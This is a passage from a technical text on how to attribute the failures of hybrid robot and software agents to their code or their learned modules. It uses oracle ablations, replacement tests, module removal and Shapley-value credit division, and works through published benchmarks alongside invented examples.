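With a hybrid agent, the engineer can solve this more directly by replaying the recorded answer to the question about cups, which is still valid because the greeting isn't among that question's inputs. The greeting's apparent effect then drops to zero. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly recommends rerunning only the steps that depend on the changed one. This rarely helps with the agents that Shah studies, because the model reads the full history before each action, which makes every step depend on all the earlier ones.

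The point-of-commitment rule has other weaknesses for a program with a detector and a threshold. Neither varies between reruns, so redrawing them has no effect of its own, however bad they are. In the tea run, redrawing the grip saves the tea in 4 of 20 control runs, and the grasp is the last step at which anything can vary, so the rule attributes the failure to the grasp. CanTest's earliest-error rule would attribute it to the detector, assuming its oracle counts the mug's low score as an error.

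The verdict can also change with the number of reruns. If redrawing a late step saves the run 5% of the time, the interval will usually include zero after 20 reruns but not after 2,000, so adding reruns moves the blame to that later step.

Shah validated the method only on synthetic models and demonstrated it with mocked tools. One model had three steps, and the method correctly identified the middle one as decisive. In another, two steps caused a failure only together, which requires a different calculation that a later section covers. These tests show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not how often it would find the right step in a real agent's failure.

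### When any of K replacements will do

CausalFlow, the debugging method mentioned earlier, gives a step a score of 1 if any of K replacements for that step makes the failed run succeed. The main experiments use K = 3.

This rule becomes easier to satisfy as K grows. Suppose a step was perfectly sound, but any rerun from it has a 5% chance of succeeding because the agent makes its later choices again. The chance that the step scores 1 is then 1 − 0.95^K:

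| K | Chance of blaming a sound step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

If a failed run contains ten such steps, the chance of blaming at least one of them is already 79% at K = 3. A step that scores 1 keeps that score as K increases, so with enough attempts nearly every step is marked responsible.

Bonagiri and colleagues found that K = 3 was enough to identify most of the runs they could repair, and that further attempts added little. But the number of repaired runs can level off while the number of blamed steps per run keeps growing. In a separate test with K = 5, 851 of 1,175 steps had at least two successful replacements. For 100 failed runs on grade-school math problems, 615 of 825 steps did, or about six such steps per run. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that most repaired runs have only one or two responsible steps.

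These numbers are high partly because of luck and partly because the replacements are very strong. The language model that writes them receives the correct answer to the task, with an instruction not to use it directly. Without the answer, the success rate per replacement fell from 63% to 41% on a set of difficult web questions, hardly changed on math problems, and rose slightly on programming tasks.

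Bonagiri and colleagues also report that 68% to 84% of the steps CausalFlow blamed were blamed correctly, depending on the benchmark. They count the blame as correct if some replacement for the step rescues the run, which is the same condition CausalFlow used to blame it. Like CanTest's repair rates, this measure can't detect when a replacement rescues the run at the wrong step.

Counting how often a replacement succeeds, and subtracting the control, avoids the problem with K, because more attempts make the estimate more precise without pushing it upward. The count also distinguishes a step that 5 of 5 replacements fix from one that a single replacement fixes. Liao and Liang applied the acceptance rules of CausalFlow and two other published methods to their own agent's reruns. The corrections these rules accepted helped the agent by 23 to 58 points less than those with the highest measured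 gain.

### Rescue is not blame

Even a precise estimate of a replacement's effect shows only that a different output from that call would have prevented the failure. The original mistake may have been made elsewhere.

In a simple case from the math problems, an agent gets 12 instead of 14 at step 3 and carries the 12 through steps 4 to 8. Writing the right number at any of those steps fixes the answer, even though steps 4 to 8 correctly used the number they received. Similarly, replacing the robot's grasping skill with a slower one reduced the spills from 16 to 5, and a perfectly steady arm would have prevented them all. A flip test with that arm would attribute the spills to the grasp, even though they resulted from a choice the robot had already made.

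Canale and Soulis accept the objection but still defend their measure. In their example, an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Making it read the policy at step 5 repairs the run, and so does making it pay the right amount at step 40. Their benchmark counts both corrections because, they argue, an operator mainly wants to know whether a correction works. They add that a study of why agents fail also needs labels for where each failure originated.

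*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also distinguishes the origin of a failure from the decisive step. The origin is the earliest deviation that led to the failure, and the decisive step is the one whose correction would have avoided it. The origin can come well before the decisive step.

Canale and Soulis are partly right about operators. If paying the right amount at step 40 always worked, nobody would need to care about step 5. But when a rerun succeeds this way, it uses an output that somebody supplied by hand for that one episode. To prevent the next failure, an engineer has to change something in the agent so that it acts differently without that help. An agent that hasn't read the policy will probably get the next customer's refund wrong too.

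To blame a callee, the engineer needs to show that its output was wrong given the inputs it received and that a correct output would have changed the outcome. CanTest checks both, though its oracles are imperfect. CausalFlow and Causal Agent Replay check only the second.

In the tea run, the vision-language model meets both conditions if the outcome is the spill, but not if it is lifting the mug, because that was never one of the model's options. The grasping skill is harder to judge because it depends on whether anyone required the skill to carry a cup filled to the brim without spilling.

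Some failures can't be traced to a single step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, searched 596 failed runs of customer-service agents for an action that made the goal unreachable. Only 66 runs (11%) contained one. Most of the failures were omissions, in which the agent stopped while it could still have completed the task.

The household robot fails in this way if it says "I see no cup that is safe to lift" when an empty mug is in plain view. A higher score, a lower threshold or a different answer from the model might each have led it to the mug. The flip test can find these corrections, but the robot took no irreversible action that would single out one of them as the decisive step.

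### What a fair replacement must respect

A replacement is better evidence that the callee made a mistake the closer it is to something the callee could have returned. First of all, this means it should rely only on information the callee had. Liao and Liang used a planner that knew the full state of the simulated household, including what was inside closed containers. In 29 of 30 failed runs, all selected because some correction helped, the best correction came from the planner. But an agent that opens the wrong cupboard hasn't made a mistake if it had no information about where to look. CanTest's route finder has a similar advantage, since it uses a complete map of a home that the agent is still exploring.

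The replacement also has to contain only the kind of information the original call could return. A detector returns boxes and scores, so its replacement shouldn't contain a hint about which cup to pick. For text, Canale and Soulis enforced this by deleting the free-text reasons attached to a replacement action and shortening its other text, so that the model proposing it couldn't pass instructions to the agent. CausalFlow's replacements have no comparable protection, and a reasoning step written by a model that has seen the answer can easily contain that answer.

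A replacement output can have the right form and still be one the callee would never produce. If the detector scores the mug between 0.50 and 0.70 in neighboring video frames, 0.65 is a fair replacement for 0.55, but this detector wouldn't give a score of 1.00. Substituting 1.00 can still show how much a perfect detector would help, though if the episode then succeeds, that is weak evidence that 0.55 was a blunder.

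For a robot, the timing of the replacement also matters. An oracle can answer instantly, while the vision-language model takes four seconds, during which somebody may move the cup. If the replacement arrives sooner than the original answer did, the engineer has changed both the answer and the delay, and either change could explain why the robot now succeeds with the tea. The simplest precaution is to delay the replacement until the original answer would have arrived.

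## Comparing success rates with perfect, learned and missing modules

Replacing the detector's output in the tea run shows whether a better detector would have prevented that one failure. An engineer deciding whether to spend three months on a better detector needs to know how many failures it would prevent across all the kitchens where the robot works. The usual way to find out is to run a large set of episodes with the learned detector, run them again with an oracle (a stand-in that returns the correct output), and compare the success rates.

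### The oracle ablation

This comparison is an oracle ablation, and it measures

Δ = S(P, oracle) − S(P, learned),

where S is the success rate and P is the program. The program has to be the same in both terms, and so do the other callees, the starting states and the definition of success.

Suppose the household robot works in 200 simulated kitchens, and success means lifting an empty, undamaged cup. In the oracle runs, the simulator supplies the list of cups that are really in view, each with a score of 1.00. These are invented results:

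| | Succeeds with the oracle | Fails with the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with the learned detector | 118 | 6 |
| Fails with the learned detector | 42 | 34 |

The robot succeeds in 124 kitchens (62%) with the learned detector and in 160 (80%) with the oracle, so Δ is 18 percentage points.

If the engineer had used a different set of 200 kitchens for each condition, the standard error of Δ would be about 4.4 points. Using the same kitchens reduces it, because only the kitchens where the two outcomes differ contribute to Δ. With b kitchens that only the oracle rescues, c kitchens that succeed only with the learned detector, and n kitchens in total,

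standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Here b is 42 and c is 6, which gives a standard error of 3.2 points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12 to 24 points. Running each kitchen five times with different random seeds would reduce the noise further, but the 1,000 runs would still cover only 200 independent kitchens. The engineer should therefore average the five runs within each kitchen before calculating the standard error.

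Perfect detection made things worse in six kitchens. Some of these cases were probably due to chance, since the grasp can turn out differently each time. In others, the learned detector may have missed a full cup of tea, leaving only the empty mug on the list. The oracle adds the full cup back, and the vision-language model picks it instead of the mug. Δ is therefore a net figure, combining 42 kitchens where perfect detection helped and 6 where it hurt. The next section covers errors that cancel or combine.

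### What the remaining failures show

The robot still fails in 40 kitchens with perfect detection. The oracle rules out only a wrong list from `detect`, so these failures could still have causes other than the code. The program also calls a vision-language model and a grasping skill, and either can fail when the list of cups is correct. A few kitchens may contain no cup that the arm can reach.

Δ describes the detector in combination with a particular program, so it isn't the detector's share of the blame either. Suppose the engineer lowers the program's threshold from 0.60 to 0.50, and success with the learned detector rises from 62% to 74%. Success with the oracle stays at 80%, because a cup that scores 1.00 passes either threshold. Δ therefore falls from 18 points to 6, although the detector has not changed.

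Perfect input can also hide bad code. When every cup scores 1.00, line 2 of the program never discards a cup, and a threshold of 0.99 would perform as well as 0.60. The oracle runs therefore don't test how the program handles uncertain scores, which is a large part of its purpose.

To measure what better code could achieve, the engineer has to do the opposite experiment, keeping the learned callees and replacing the program. Fu and colleagues provide the figures for one such comparison, though they collected them for another purpose. With real perception in simulation, programs written by a small model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, stacked one cube on another in 4% of trials, while programs written by human experts did so in 73%. Better code could therefore raise the small model's success rate by at least 69 percentage points with no improvement in perception. The possible gain may be larger, because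 the experts' programs aren't perfect. The experts needed up to a day to write programs for the simple cube tasks, and two to three weeks for each of the harder tasks, such as inserting a peg.

The gains from the two experiments needn't add up to the total number of failures. An oracle detector and a better threshold can each fix the failure in the same kitchen, and both may fail to help in a kitchen where the gripper drops the cup.

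### Perfect tools in a smart home

*OmniSmartHome* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reports an oracle ablation with well over a thousand episodes. The benchmark tests agents that control household devices in response to spoken requests. Some requests, such as "Turn that off", make sense only if the agent can see where the speaker is pointing. Others refer to a humming noise, the light "on my right", or "my room". The agent receives an image and a sound recording, identifies the device, then operates it through a simulator.

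The agent is a language model that picks one tool call at a time, so it isn't a hybrid agent in the strict sense. But some of its tools are neural networks, which estimate where a person is pointing, which way they are facing, where a sound comes from and who is speaking. Jung and colleagues replaced these with oracle tools that return the true locations of people, their head positions and the sources of sounds from the simulator. They ran the comparison with the model Qwen3-Omni-Think:

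| | Correct device (%) | Request fulfilled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No perception tools | 66.4 | 47.9 |
| Learned tools | 65.8 | 47.1 |
| Oracle tools | 69.5 | 51.1 |
| Learned tools plus guidance (PROME) | 70.9 | 54.1 |

Δ is 4.0 points for fulfilled requests. PROME, in the last row, uses the ordinary learned tools but, before each step, adds a short suggestion about what evidence to gather next. It did better than the oracle tools. Jung and colleagues conclude that its advantage comes from how the agent organizes and uses evidence rather than from better perception.

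The reported success rates have no margins of error. The synthetic part of the benchmark has 1,360 episodes, so if we treat the conditions as independent samples, the 95% interval for Δ is about 0.2 to 7.8 points. The interval for the 3.0-point gap between PROME and the oracle tools includes zero. Every condition used the same episodes, so a paired calculation might well show that PROME is ahead, but it requires the results for individual episodes.

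An oracle tool is useful only if the agent calls it and draws the right conclusion from the answer, which may explain why perfect perception helps so little. Jung and colleagues examined failures by four models running without the perception tools, and many of these failures suggest problems that better measurements wouldn't solve. In some failures involving "my room", the agent never tried to find out who was speaking. Other failures involved left and right. When speakers face the camera, the device on their right appears on the left of the image. Three of the four models chose wrongly in more than 70% of these cases, although there were only 12 of them. An oracle can report exactly which way the speaker is facing, but the agent still has to swap left and right.

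The agents also made mistakes after identifying the device. When Qwen3-Omni-Think chose correctly, it fulfilled the request 72.8% of the time. Even an oracle that simply named the right device would therefore probably leave more than a quarter of requests unfulfilled. (The true figure could be worse, since the requests where the agent now picks the wrong device may also be harder to carry out.)

The table lacks a row for PROME with oracle tools. If the benefits of guidance and perfect perception added up, that combination would fulfill 58.1% of requests. The real result could be higher, because guidance would lead the agent to call the perfect tools at the right moments. It could also be lower, because PROME learned its suggestions partly from how useful the imperfect tools had been, so it might rarely recommend a tool that used to give poor answers.

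### Making perception worse by a known amount

Another approach starts with perfect perception and adds errors. *PRISM* (Lim, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this with a simulated household agent that carries out instructions in apartments of four to eight rooms. The reference agent runs a fixed loop. At each step, the code passes a list of visible objects to a language model, which summarizes the agent's progress and predicts which room it should go to. The code then passes the result to a second language-model call, which picks one action. The code allows only actions that are possible for the chosen object.

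In most of their experiments, the list of visible objects comes straight from the simulator. On a smaller set of tasks, with GPT-5.2 in both language-model roles, Lim and colleagues also removed objects at random, or had a vision-language model identify the objects from the camera image:

| Source of the object list | Success (%) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 74 | 26.6 |
| Simulator, with 20% of objects removed | 72 | 26.6 |
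| Simulator, with 40% of objects removed | 64 | 31.0 |
| Vision-language model | 62 | 34.0 |

The first and last rows form an oracle ablation, with a Δ of 12 points. This probably understates how much real perception lowers the success rate, because the simulator still helps the agent in the last row. The vision-language model only outputs the types of object it recognizes, such as "bottle", and the simulator then supplies the identity of every visible object of that type. The agent also has a correct inventory of which objects are in which rooms. The success rate would probably fall further for a robot that had to build this inventory from its own imperfect observations.

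The middle rows are useful for a designer who hasn't chosen a detector yet. They suggest that the agent can work with a detector that misses one object in five, but has serious problems with one that misses two in five. This only follows if the detector's misses are close to random. If each view has an independent 40% chance of leaving out a white mug, the chance that the agent still hasn't seen the mug after three views is 0.4³, or about 6%. But a detector that can't tell white mugs from white walls will miss the mug in all three views, even if it misses far fewer objects overall.

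Lim and colleagues use this distinction to explain why the vision-language model did worse than removing 40% of objects at random. They describe its errors as systematic and concentrated on objects the task depends on, such as a refrigerator. The explanation is plausible, but the success rates barely support it. The paper reports 45 tasks, but 74% of 45 isn't a whole number. All its success rates for this set are even whole numbers, as they would be with 50 episodes. If there were 50, the difference between 64% and 62% would be a single episode, and the 95% interval for Δ would run from about −6 to 30 points, treating the two conditions as independent samples.

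Chance could therefore account for most of the differences in the table. With 500 episodes per condition instead of 50, the interval for a 12-point difference would be about 6 to 18 points.

### Perfect movement

An oracle is harder to define for a controller than for a detector. A cup detector should list the cups in view, but the correct output of a navigation skill depends on what the robot will do when it arrives.

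In *Habitat 2.0*, Szot, Clegg and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot to tidy an apartment, put away groceries and set a table. Learning a whole job with a single network proved too difficult, so they gave the robot a perfect task planner, which broke each job into steps, and trained a separate skill for each kind of step. Grasping was idealized too, since the robot could snap an object into its gripper once its hand was within 15 centimeters.

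The plan was correct and the gripper never failed, but the robot still had what Szot and colleagues call "hand-off problems". The navigation skill stopped where the arm couldn't do its work, or the robot opened a drawer only partway and couldn't reach the object inside, or it knocked away something it needed later. Each skill could roughly complete its own task and still leave the next one in a situation it couldn't handle.

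Suppose an engineer wants to know how much a perfect navigation skill would help, and uses an oracle that has the simulator place the robot directly in front of the fridge. If the oracle puts the robot half a meter away, where the learned skill usually stops, and the door needs more room to open, Δ will be close to zero. If it instead puts the robot where the door can open and the arm can reach the milk, Δ may be large. But choosing that spot requires knowledge about opening and reaching that nobody expected the navigation skill to have. The engineer should therefore report how the oracle chooses the robot's position, as well as the success rate.

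Placing the robot directly at its destination also means it can't run out of time or hit furniture on the way. In Habitat 2.0, an episode counts as a failure if the robot's total contact force exceeds a limit, so some of the apparent benefit of perfect navigation could come from avoided collisions. To separate this from the benefit of stopping in the right place, the engineer could let the learned skill drive and then move the robot the last half meter to the ideal spot.

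Some newer benchmarks give every agent perfect movement. In PRISM, calling `pick_up` puts a bottle in the agent's hand if the hand is empty and the bottle is within 1.5 meters. This makes planning easier to study, because a slipping gripper can't cause a failure. It also means that a 74% success rate is for an agent with an ideal arm, and a real robot with the same plans would do worse.

### Programs written for perfect input

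The definition of Δ requires the program to stay the same, but many published comparisons between perfect and learned perception use a separately written program for each.

Fu and colleagues' benchmark, a well-designed example, has four single-attempt tiers, S1 to S4. In S1 and S2, the language model writes programs with the same high-level functions, but in S1 those functions read the true positions and outlines of objects from the simulator, and in S2 they work from color and depth images. Fu and colleagues introduced S1 to separate planning mistakes from perception mistakes, and on average the models did better in S1. S3 and S4 also use real perception, but they replace the high-level functions with low-level ones, with usage examples in S3 and without them in S4. The drop from S2 to S3 therefore comes from harder programming and isn't evidence about the quality of perception.

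A model writes a new program in every trial, so even S1 and S2 don't compare the same code under two conditions. This may not matter much, because if the prompt is the same in both tiers, the model has no information about whether the positions will be exact, and the programs will differ only by chance. With 100 trials per task, those differences mostly average out. In 20 trials of cube stacking, Gemini-3-Pro took an average of 6.8 seconds to write a program in S1 and 9.6 seconds in S2. This is a small hint that the programs or prompts might differ, though a busy server could also explain it. Saving the S2 programs and running them again with true positions would be an easy way to remove the doubt.

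The problem is more serious when the author can see how the program performs and revise it. An author who has only ever had perfect detection might write this for the household robot:

```python
image = camera.photo()
cup = detect(image, "cup")[0]
grasp(image, cup.box)
```

After a week with the learned detector, the same author might have written this:

```python
for attempt in range(3):
    image = camera.photo()
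    cups = [c for c in detect(image, "cup") if c.score >= 0.60]
    if cups and grasp(image, shrink(cups[0].box, 0.9)):
        break
```

The second program takes a new photo if nothing scores high enough or the grasp fails. It also shrinks each box by a tenth, because this detector tends to draw them too large. Suppose the engineer runs both programs with both kinds of detection and gets these invented success rates:

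| | True positions | Learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| Program written for true positions | 88% | 45% |
| Program written for the learned detector | 84% | 70% |

Δ is 43 points for the first program and 14 for the second. Testing each program only under the conditions it was written for would give 88% and 70%, but the 18-point difference isn't the effect of the detector on either program. With true positions, the second program does slightly worse than the first because it shrinks boxes that were already the right size.

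Chen and colleagues, whose experiments with different kinds of run reports appeared earlier, tested how much this history matters. In one condition, a coding agent first spent several rounds revising its program with exact positions and shapes from the simulator, then several more with camera-based perception. In the other, it had camera-based perception throughout. Chen and colleagues tested the final programs on ten new layouts with ordinary perception, and averaged the results over three runs:

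| Task | Exact positions first | Cameras throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Threading | 86% | 2% |
| Mug Cleanup | 93% | 77% |
| USB-C Insertion | 31% | 16% |
| Coffee | 76% | 64% |
| Gear Meshing | 33% | 40% |
| Kitchen | 33% | 62% |
| Tool Hanging | 16% | 63% |
| All seven tasks | 52% | 46% |

The programs in both columns used the same perception in the final test, so any differences beyond chance must come from the programs. The differences are very large for Threading and Tool Hanging.

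The overall advantage of 6 points for starting with exact positions depends entirely on one task, Threading. Without it, starting with exact positions averages 47%, compared with 54% for using cameras throughout. With only three runs per task, the smaller differences could also be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues found that when agents switched from exact positions to cameras, they tended to patch their existing program and keep its structure. These programs called an average of 12.0 skills at the end of the first phase and 12.7 at the end of the second, compared with 16.1 for programs developed with cameras throughout. Programs from the first phase usually had less code for checking results and recovering from mistakes. In Threading, the agent seems to have found a sound method while perception was easy, and it still worked with cameras. In Kitchen, the agent settled on a grasp that needed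 more precision than the cameras could provide.

On Tool Hanging, the agent's programs succeeded less than 10% of the time during the phase with exact positions, while agents that had never had perfect information wrote programs that succeeded 63% of the time. The low success rate with an oracle was therefore due to those particular programs, and better ones were possible even with worse perception. An engineer who saw only the oracle result would reasonably conclude that perception wasn't the problem, since the robot failed even with perfect information about the wrench.

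Programs developed with perfect input aren't always fragile. Fu and colleagues trained a small model only on true positions, and it improved with real perception too. In simulation, its success rate rose from 4% to 44% at stacking cubes and from 30% to 93% at wiping up a spill. On a real robot, stacking rose from 12% to 76% in 25 trials. The example programs suggest that the improvement carried over because training corrected mistakes that would cause failure with any perception system. Before training, for instance, the model wrote a program that moved the empty gripper above the green cube and opened it, without picking up the red one. A model trained with real perception might have done better still, but Fu and colleagues didn't train one.

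The safest design tests both programs under both conditions, as in the invented table. If that requires too many resources, the engineer should test the program that will run on the robot, unchanged, with the oracle.

### Taking a module away

An engineer may also want to know whether the agent needs a module at all, perhaps because the module is slow or costs money for each call. The obvious test is to remove the module and see how far the success rate falls, but the result depends on what the program receives in place of the module's output.

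Lim and colleagues' household agent relies on a running summary of what it has already done. When they removed the summary, success fell from 74% to 38%, and the agent kept returning to finished parts of the task. When they replaced it with a plain list of past actions, which ordinary code can keep without calling a network, success was 62%. The summary therefore raised success by 36 points over no record, but by only 12 over the list. The 12-point gain is the relevant figure for an engineer who wants to save money on model calls, though it is small enough to be partly chance with so few episodes.

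An average can conceal the cases where a module is essential. Jung and colleagues removed all images and sound from one agent, which used the model Gemini-2.5-Flash, and gave it only a transcript of the request. For requests that involved pointing, the result depended on how many devices of the same type were in the room:

| Requests with a pointing gesture | With images and sound | Transcript only |
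|---|---|---|
| One device of that type | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Two or more devices of that type | 27.8% | 2.8% |

If a room has only one lamp, "turn on that lamp" is clear without a picture, and the agent chose the right device slightly more often when it had no picture. With two lamps, it almost never chose correctly from the words alone. The camera would seem unnecessary to an engineer who tested mostly in rooms with one lamp.

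ViperGPT, which answers questions about pictures by writing short Python programs, has been through the most thorough removal experiments. Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023) investigated the source of its good results in *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*. ViperGPT's programs can call a function that sends a question about the image to BLIP-2, a network that can also answer such questions without any program. If the good results came mostly from BLIP-2, the code around it might be adding little.

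ViperGPT did better than BLIP-2 alone when people selected its modules for each benchmark, but not when it used a more general selection that didn't depend on the benchmark. The advantage therefore came largely from their choice of which functions to offer for each kind of question, rather than from the general idea of writing programs or from any one network.

Khandelwal and colleagues also tested the system without BLIP-2, and with BLIP-2 as its only module. The system kept much of its performance in both tests, so BLIP-2 seems mostly sufficient by itself but also largely replaceable. Both can be true because the modules' contributions can overlap.

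Suppose the full system answers 100 questions correctly. With only BLIP-2 it still answers 90 of them, and with only the other modules it answers 80. Then either set of modules can handle at least 90 + 80 − 100 = 70 of the questions on its own. For example, if the question is how many dogs are in a picture, BLIP-2 can answer "three", or the program can call an object detector and count the boxes. As with the backup search for a spill, the system can still answer if either method is removed.

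The losses from removing modules therefore can't be used as shares of the credit. In this example, removing BLIP-2 reduces the number of correct answers by 20, and removing everything else reduces it by 10. Those losses add up to 30, which would leave 70 correct answers credited to no module.

The calculation also assumes that the full set of modules correctly answers every question that a smaller set does, which may not be true. More functions give the language model more ways to write a bad program. For example, the program might count objects with a weak detector and get the wrong number when asking BLIP-2 directly would have given the right answer.

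In these experiments, too, the language model wrote new programs for each set of modules. When BLIP-2 was unavailable, the model had this information and wrote programs that used other functions. The remaining performance therefore measures how well the whole system, including the language model, works without BLIP-2, rather than how much any existing program depended on it. Removing BLIP-2 from an existing program would make it stop with an error when it reached the missing function, and a question that a rewritten program could easily answer would count as a failure.

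Both measurements are useful, but for different decisions. Someone choosing which networks to pay for next year should measure the loss after the programs are rewritten, since they will be rewritten anyway. Someone who needs to know what happens when a network goes offline unexpectedly should disconnect it and leave the programs unchanged.

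## Failures that the code and the network cause together

Removing ViperGPT's overlapping modules one at a time understates what they contribute together. Similarly, an engineer can precisely measure how much a better detector and better code each help separately, and still badly misjudge how much both repairs would help together.

### Two repairs that need each other

Suppose one version of the household robot has two faults. Its detector often misses cups that stand under a shelf, where the light is poor. Its code always brings the arm down from above, so the arm hits the shelf whenever it reaches for one of these cups. An engineer runs the robot in 100 simulated kitchens under four conditions, with these invented results:

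| Successes in 100 kitchens | Original code | Repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| Learned detector | 40 | 50 |
| Perfect detector | 55 | 90 |

The two repairs together add 50 successes, but the gain from each one depends on which comes first:

| Order of repairs | Gain from the detector | Gain from the code |
|---|---|---|
| Detector, then code | 55 − 40 = 15 | 90 − 55 = 35 |
| Code, then detector | 90 − 50 = 40 | 50 − 40 = 10 |

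Suppose a kitchen robot has to reach a cup, and the only safe one is under a shelf. If the detector were perfect, it would find the cup, but the code would still drive the arm into the shelf. If only the code were repaired, the arm could reach the cup, but the learned detector would still miss it. Either fault is enough to make the run fail, so the robot needs both repairs.

The interaction is the part of the gain that appears only when the engineer makes both changes:

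interaction = S(both) − S(detector only) − S(code only) + S(neither) = 90 − 55 − 50 + 40 = 25.

If neither repair ever turns a success into a failure, this number is the count of kitchens that need both repairs minus the count where either repair alone would be enough. At least 25 kitchens here therefore need both. An interaction of zero wouldn't prove that the faults are independent, because equal numbers of the two kinds of kitchen would cancel out.

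An engineer who tests one repair at a time gains 15 successes from one and 10 from the other, which add up to only half of the 50 available. The engineer might reasonably conclude that neither repair is worth three months of work.

Testing one repair at a time leads to the opposite mistake when either repair would be enough. In the tea run, either a higher score for the mug or a lower threshold would have kept the mug on the list. Suppose another robot fails mostly in this way. It succeeds in 40 kitchens as it is, 85 with a perfect detector, 80 with repaired code, and 90 with both. The separate gains are 45 and 40, which add up to 85, but making both repairs gains only 50. The interaction is 90 − 85 − 80 + 40 = −35, because many of the same kitchens are counted in both separate gains.

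### Dividing the credit

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Applied to repairs, the Shapley value of a part is its average gain over every possible order:

φ(i) = average over all orders of [v(earlier parts and i) − v(earlier parts)],

where v is the number of successes that a set of repairs adds. For the robot with the shelf problem, the detector gets (15 + 40) / 2 = 27.5 and the code gets (10 + 35) / 2 = 22.5. These add up to 50, as they should.

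Causal Agent Replay, the tool that redraws an agent's steps, includes this calculation for failures that happen only if two steps both go wrong. Correcting either step prevents the failure, so testing one step at a time assigns full responsibility to each. Shah checked the calculation on an artificial model with three steps, two of which cause a bad outcome only if both fail. For a run in which both failed, the correct total effect is 0.91. This is consistent with each step failing 30% of the time when redrawn, since 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.

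With those numbers, redrawing one step while the other stays bad lowers the chance of a bad outcome from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.70. Redrawing it after the other step has been redrawn lowers the chance from 0.3 to 0.09, an effect of 0.21. Each step's correct share is the average of these two effects, 0.455. Shah's tool estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for the third, while the single-step effects added up to more than the true total. The tool therefore divides a planted interaction correctly, at least in a model this small.

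Shapley's rule is the only one with all four of the following properties. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable parts get equal shares, and a part that never makes a difference gets nothing. The fourth property is that if an engineer adds the results from two sets of kitchens, each part's share of the combined result is the sum of its shares in the two sets.

The rule also gives every order equal weight, even though an engineer will make the repairs in one particular order, and in a real run the detector always acts before the code that uses its output. A variant of the rule respects such an ordering, but a theoretical study by Kelen and colleagues (2023) found that it gives counterintuitive results outside a restricted class of models.

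The shares also depend on how the engineer counts the parts. Suppose the code repair consists of two edits, and neither has any effect without the other. If the engineer treats them as separate parts, the detector's share falls from 27.5 to 23.3 and each edit gets 13.3. The code's total is now 26.7, which is larger than the detector's share, although the robot and the repairs have not changed.

The number of runs is another difficulty, since n parts have 2ⁿ combinations. Two parts need four sets of runs, but ten parts need 1,024, which is more than 100,000 episodes at 100 per combination. Shah's tool keeps to a fixed number of episodes by sampling random orders of the parts. It reruns any combination that comes up more than once, because reusing the old result would make the estimates look more certain than they are.

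### Why fair shares are not a repair plan

The two invented robots have the same Shapley values. For the robot in which either repair is usually enough, the detector gets (45 + 10) / 2 = 27.5 and the code gets (40 + 5) / 2 = 22.5. An engineer who knows only these shares can't tell whether a perfect detector would raise the number of successes from 40 to 85 or only to 55.

*CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) simulates agents that deal with payment problems. The agents are ordinary deterministic programs, and the messages they rely on can arrive late, twice, out of order or not at all. In one episode, a missing message and an out-of-order one together cost the merchant $28. The Shapley calculation assigns $14 of the loss to each message, but repairing either one alone saves the full $28.

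For repairs, Sharma recommends searching for the smallest set of faults whose joint repair removes the loss, starting with single faults and then trying pairs. This search took an average of 2.3 replays per episode, compared with 280.1 for computing the Shapley values. Repairing the sets it found removed all the loss the faults caused, compared with 82.4% when only the fault with the largest individual effect was repaired.

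The difference comes from faults like those of the shelf robot. Sharma planted two such faults, each sufficient to cause the loss, in 70 test episodes. Making one repair at a time never identified the cause, because the remaining fault still caused the loss. In a separate set of episodes without planted causes, the effects of single repairs did not add up to the total 27.8% of the time (95% interval 23.3% to 32.3%). In 5.6% of episodes, no single repair appeared to help, even though repairing everything changed the loss.

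These rates come from one simulator, and robots may have more or fewer interactions. The search would also take more replays on a robot whose grasp varies from run to run. Sharma needed one replay to test each set of repairs, while a robot engineer might need 20 or more.

An attribution tool can also miss a joint cause because it can't change one of the parts. Sharma tested a method that could replace the agent's actions but couldn't repair messages. It attributed to the agent all $114,383 of the losses that faulty messages had caused in the planted episodes. Sharma points out that the method couldn't have produced any other result. A tool that can replace only the outputs of neural networks likewise couldn't reveal that the robot's code brings the arm down from above.

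### Repairs to a captioning system

Researchers were having people stand in for parts of vision systems by 2011, to see which part held the system back. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, developed this into a method for testing repairs, alone and together, before anyone builds them. They applied it to a system that writes captions for photos using three learned components:

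1. A visual detector lists words that fit the photo, with a score for each.
2. A language model turns the words into 500 likely captions, without access to the photo.
3. A reranker picks the caption that best matches the photo.

Paid online workers corrected the components' outputs for 1,000 photos. They added and removed words, deleted captions that made no sense or weren't fluent, and chose the best of the reranker's top ten. The system then continued from the corrected output, and workers judged the final captions.

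| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 50% |

The system's designers had assumed that a better detector would help more than a better reranker, but the better reranker helped more. Testing the corrections was also fairly cheap, as the complete set for 1,000 photos cost $1,850, including the workers' judgments.

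Correcting each component alone gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points, which add up to 27.5. Correcting all three together gained 29.1 points. The net interaction is therefore only 1.6 points, which could easily be chance. On average, testing one component at a time would have worked well for these designers.

For some photos the components do depend on one another, which the average doesn't show. For 19.2% of the photos, most workers found no suitable caption among the top ten, so even a perfect reranker couldn't have picked a good one. These photos needed better output from the detector or the language model. For other photos, the top ten contained a good caption despite the detector's mistakes, so choosing a better caption from the ten was enough.

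Nushi and colleagues call components entangled when the quality of one depends on another's output, or when it isn't clear which component is responsible for what. In one of their examples, the caption mentions a blender that isn't in the photo. The detector had output "blender" with a low score of 0.57, the language model had used the word in an implausible sentence, and the reranker had chosen that sentence despite the low score. Each component could have prevented the mistake, much like the three parts of the robot in the tea run.

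### When a correction makes the result worse

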